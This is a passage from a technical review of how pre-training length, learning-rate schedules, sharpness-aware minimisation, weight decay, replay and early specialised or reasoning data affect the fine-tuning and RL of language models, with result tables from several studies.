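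There is no fixed point at which supervised training should stop and RL should begin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the best split of the budget changed with the difficulty of the target problems, and Qu's three models responded very differently to the same 100 examples. A developer can estimate pass@k before a long RL run, but the estimate has to come from the problems and number of attempts that the run will use, as Gemma's result of six solved problems out of 2,000 shows.

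## How the length and recipe of pre-training affect fine-tuning

Whether Zhang and colleagues' RL runs succeeded depended on what the pre-training text covered. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether, among base models trained on the same data, the one with the best upstream score is the best starting point for any later training. They fine-tuned the same model after different lengths of pre-training.

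### A better base model that does worse after fine-tuning

The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout the pre-training of OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on instructions and conversations, choosing for each the learning rate that gave the best score on following instructions. They also tested each fine-tuned model on ten general benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

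Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more pre-training. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations from Anthropic, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on school science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one, so the second half of pre-training brought no gain after this kind of fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

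The best length of pre-training also depended on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, their image scores kept rising with more pre-training, while their scores on some general benchmarks fell.

The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, possibly because they had not trained for long enough relative to their size. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for the larger models. If the decline depends on this ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would begin to decline at around 17 trillion tokens. Meta has already trained a model of similar size, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, on 15 trillion.

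The public checkpoints also confound the amount of training text with the final learning rate, because they come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time.

### Why longer pre-training makes a model more fragile

To remove the confounder, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, regardless of length. They then added random noise to the weights and measured the models' perplexity on web text. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better.

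Noise of the same size did more damage to models with more pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Pre-training also improves the base model, but by less and less as it continues. At first this improvement outweighs the added damage, so perplexity after the noise falls. Later the damage grows faster than the base model improves, and perplexity after the noise rises again. The curve is therefore U-shaped, and stronger noise moves its lowest point to a shorter pre-training run.

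Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. In practice, developers adjust the learning rate. A lower rate disturbs the weights less but can prevent the model from learning the new task. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model and task, very long pre-training still worsened web-text perplexity for four of the six fine-tuning tasks and performance on the task itself for two of the six.

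### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues explain the U-shape with a two-layer network that computes y = W₁W₂x. Pre-training trains the product W₁W₂ to match a d × d target matrix, whose singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d are the strengths of d independent features. Earlier work showed that a network starting from small weights learns these features one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them with longer pre-training.

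Learning feature n removes σₙ² from the loss. But if someone then adds noise of variance γ² to every weight, each learned feature also gives the noise more to disturb. The net change in the loss is

−σₙ² + 2dγ²σₙ = (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

The feature helps if σₙ is greater than 2dγ² and does harm if it is smaller. Suppose four features have strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and γ is 0.25, so 2dγ² is 0.5. The table omits a constant 0.25 that the noise adds to every row.

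| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 0 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The base model improves in every row, but the noisy model is best after two features.

The fine-tuning target has the same features as the pre-training target, but at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from σ to a new strength σ′, which adds (σ′ − σ)² to the pre-training loss. Learning the feature had reduced that loss by σ², so the extra pre-training that taught it does net harm when σ′ is more than twice σ. For instance, raising a feature from 0.4 to 1 adds 0.36 to the loss, more than the 0.16 removed by learning it. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights delays this point, but the network then learns the new task less well.

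This model explains forgetting but only part of the OLMo-1B result. In the model, fine-tuning cannot create a feature that pre-training did not reach, so without the penalty, longer pre-training can only help with the new task. With longer pre-training, however, OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, the task it was fine-tuned on.

### How much the learning rate explains

Later work connects fragility to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. In simple gradient descent with learning rate η, training becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the network out of the sharpest regions, and halving the rate lets the sharpness double. Most developers lower the rate towards the end of pre-training to reduce the loss.

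Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated a model's sharpness by adding noise to its weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Two of the models they examined, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), had a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different stages of pre-training, forgetting jumped at the same point in pre-training.

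Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens, so the final rate cannot be the whole explanation. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, which could matter.

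Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 billion weights at various learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, higher rates caused more forgetting on six general benchmarks. They recommend the lowest rate that still teaches the task, but they did not test the new skill on fresh examples, so it is unclear whether a low rate makes the model worse at the new task.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests the pre-training schedule more directly by comparing a constant learning rate with three common schedules that reduce it. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each base model. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure.

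| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Benchmarks before SFT | Benchmarks after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

In all six settings, a constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned model than decaying schedules did. When mid-training also used a constant rate, the gains after SFT were 0.8 to 1.4 points. One gain was 0.3 points, which means little alone because the decaying schedules differed from one another by up to 0.9 points in that setting. The agreement across settings is more convincing. Decay also left the smaller model two to three times as sharp as a constant rate did.

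### Pre-training for a less fragile model

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, aim for low sharpness directly. For a small change Δ to the weights, the pre-training loss rises by about

½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the sharpness in that direction. Halving κ halves the forgetting from the same amount of movement. The developer does not know the direction in advance, so Watts and colleagues use a method that reduces sharpness more generally, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM):

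1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a small distance that way.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each update needs two gradients, so SAM roughly doubles the computation. The experiments used models of 20 to 150 million weights. In a 60-million-weight model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pre-training and 0.1 after pre-training with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base models had equal pre-training loss, so it does not work simply by slowing training down.

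Two changes that take less compute had similar benefits. Raising the peak learning rate above the value that minimised pre-training loss reduced forgetting. So did shortening the final learning-rate decay to 5% of the run, although a decay of 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss.

To limit the extra computation at larger scale, Watts and colleagues used SAM only in mid-training. They started from OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained for another 50 billion, with either SAM or the usual optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on two maths collections and on general instructions, its scores dropped 31%, 22% and 35% less than the other model's. Storing the weights at 4 bits each lowered its scores 40% less. These percentages are relative to the other model's drop, so if that model lost five points,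 a 31% reduction would mean the SAM model lost about 1.5 points fewer. For a fourth dataset, of music notation, the paper's results section describes an improvement, but its conclusion reports none.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affects how well a base model adapts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes nine pre-training runs of models with 1 billion weights, one for each combination of three weight decay strengths and three learning rates. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. The model that performed best before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

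### Replaying pre-training text during fine-tuning

The damage from overtraining also depends on how abruptly training switches to the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the OLMo-1B checkpoints to compare ordinary fine-tuning with two softer transitions. One changes gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction loss. The other, replay, mixes a fixed share of pre-training text into fine-tuning. Both reduced the damage while keeping strong scores on the instruction task. The best length of pre-training therefore depends partly on how the developer will fine-tune.

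Developers usually replay old data to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve the new ability. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were new data, and measured data efficiency. An efficiency of 2 means that the comparison method would need twice as much new data to reach the same loss.

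The table includes their version of mid-training, which uses a single learning-rate schedule for both phases, so the model starts training on the new data while the rate is falling. Ordinary fine-tuning starts a new schedule instead.

| New data | Mid-training, compared with fine-tuning | Replay, added to fine-tuning | Replay, added to mid-training | Replay and some new data early, added to mid-training |
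|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.77 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Maths | 6.37 | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 9.92 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Replay helped in every case, but changing the schedule helped more for all three kinds of data. Kotha and Liang suggest that developers publish checkpoints from before the final decay, since these would be better starting points. They propose that replay helps by slightly reducing instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and by limiting overfitting to a small dataset.

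They also tried replay on existing Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights, using public text in place of Meta's unpublished training data. Accuracy on web navigation tasks rose by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%, and accuracy on questions in Basque rose by up to 2%. But replay can fail, as it did in Chen and colleagues' medical experiment.

### Can more data later replace data added early?

Kotha and Liang's last column shows how much a developer gains by also moving some of the new data into the earlier phase. For code, this gave no gain beyond that from replay. Changing only the later phase achieved 67% of the best possible gain for maths and 46% for instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replay no longer helped when three quarters of the new data had already appeared in the earlier phase.

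*The Finetuner's Fallacy* makes a stronger case for early data. Baek, Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI pre-trained 1-billion-weight models on 200 billion tokens, with or without a small share of specialised text on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each specialised collection had 300 million tokens, so a 5% share repeated it about 33 times. For each subject, they then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised text until its test loss stopped improving.

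Including the specialised text early lowered the final test loss by 0.8 to 2.0%. Models without it needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pre-training to match the result. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points on maths questions and up to 4 on music theory. On proofs, a model with 1 billion weights whose pre-training included proofs beat one with 3 billion whose pre-training did not. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not remove the difference between models with and without the early specialised text.

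Adding the data early in pre-training worked less well when the collection was small. With 3 to 30 million tokens, the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss once pre-training reached 120 billion tokens. Even at 0.1% of the pre-training mix, the model would go through a 3-million-token collection 67 times over 200 billion tokens, and it overfitted. For the 30-million-token collection, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training worked better.

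The largest differences come from reasoning data, meaning questions with worked solutions in maths, code and science. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pre-trained four 8-billion-weight models on 1 trillion tokens each. One had no added reasoning data. In the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens and came from a large, varied collection, a small, high-quality one, or both. The table gives average scores after SFT on the high-quality collection. The benchmarks after SFT were harder, so the two columns of scores cannot be compared.

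| Reasoning data in pre-training | Amount of SFT data | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | standard | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None | double | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high quality | standard | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | standard | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | standard | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the SFT data did not let the first model catch up with any of the others. After RL, the model with both collections in pre-training scored 56.7 and the model with neither scored 37.9.

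Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully replace early reasoning data, but their comparison does not match the amount of reasoning data. All four models had the same number of pre-training tokens. Three of them saw about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in that phase, whereas doubling SFT added 4.8 million examples, or 48 billion tokens even at 10,000 tokens each. The fairest comparison uses the model pre-trained with the small collection, because it saw the same material in both phases. It scored 37.3, against 34.0 for doubled SFT.

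The large collection was much better than the small one for pre-training but much worse for SFT. Averaged over the three models with reasoning data in pre-training, SFT on the small collection gave 45.0 and SFT on the large one gave 31.5.

Early exposure to data may also protect abilities from further training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on models with 135 million weights that went through pre-training, post-training and then fine-tuning on a different task. Models whose pre-training text included some of the post-training data kept more of what they had learned in post-training and also learned the final task better.

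### Mid-training on a model's own solutions

Mid-training lets developers add data without repeating all of pre-training. Zhang and colleagues showed in their controlled experiments that it can prepare a model for RL. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, asked whether this works even when the model generates all the data itself.

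They prompted Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to solve about 7,000 school maths problems in up to 64 ways each, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They kept the correct solutions that followed the requested approach, trained the model on them, and then applied RL. The table shows average pass@64 on six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
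| None before RL | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| Mid-training, 16 solutions per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |

RL alone lowered pass@64, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models, but RL after mid-training did not. RRV and colleagues argue that mid-training keeps several next words plausible at points where approaches diverge. In their analysis, if the model gives a word a probability of 1 − ε, one RL update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². If N words are equally likely, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). This factor is 0.0004 for a word at 98% and about 0.19 for one of four equally likely words, so RL can still shift the model between approaches when several words remain plausible.

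With the same 7,408 mid-training examples, 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave about 7% better results, in relative terms, than one solution to each of 7,408 problems. Mid-training on solutions with wrong answers made the later RL worse than no mid-training. The experiment shows that a developer can improve the result of RL by adding a phase before it that supplies no outside solutions, but the starting model had already been through post-training, so the effect on a base model was not tested.

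### How large the interactions are

Changes to the length or schedule of pre-training mostly moved scores after fine-tuning by 1 to 3 points. Pre-training or SFT as a whole can have a much larger effect. In Hassid and colleagues' maths test, SFT took the smallest model from solving almost no problems to solving most of them, and pre-training added about 16 points to the final score. For a team with a poor base model or poor SFT data, fixing that matters more than adjusting learning-rate decay. But a better schedule takes almost no extra computation, while OLMo-1B's second 1.5 trillion tokens doubled the computation and brought no gain after instruction tuning.

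Akter and colleagues found differences of up to 21 points, which is as large as many gains from a whole training phase, but most of that is not an interaction between pre-training and fine-tuning. Reasoning data also improved the base models, so a developer choosing by the base model's score would have included it. The interaction is clearer in the last two rows of their table, where the two models tied before SFT and differed by about 4 points after it.

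The evidence on larger models is mixed. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, specialised data introduced early in pre-training helped more as models grew from 300 million to 3 billion weights. SAM helped more the longer pre-training lasted. Overtraining did not appear at 7 billion weights. The largest models in any of these experiments have 8 billion weights, so the size of these effects in the much larger models that companies sell is unknown.
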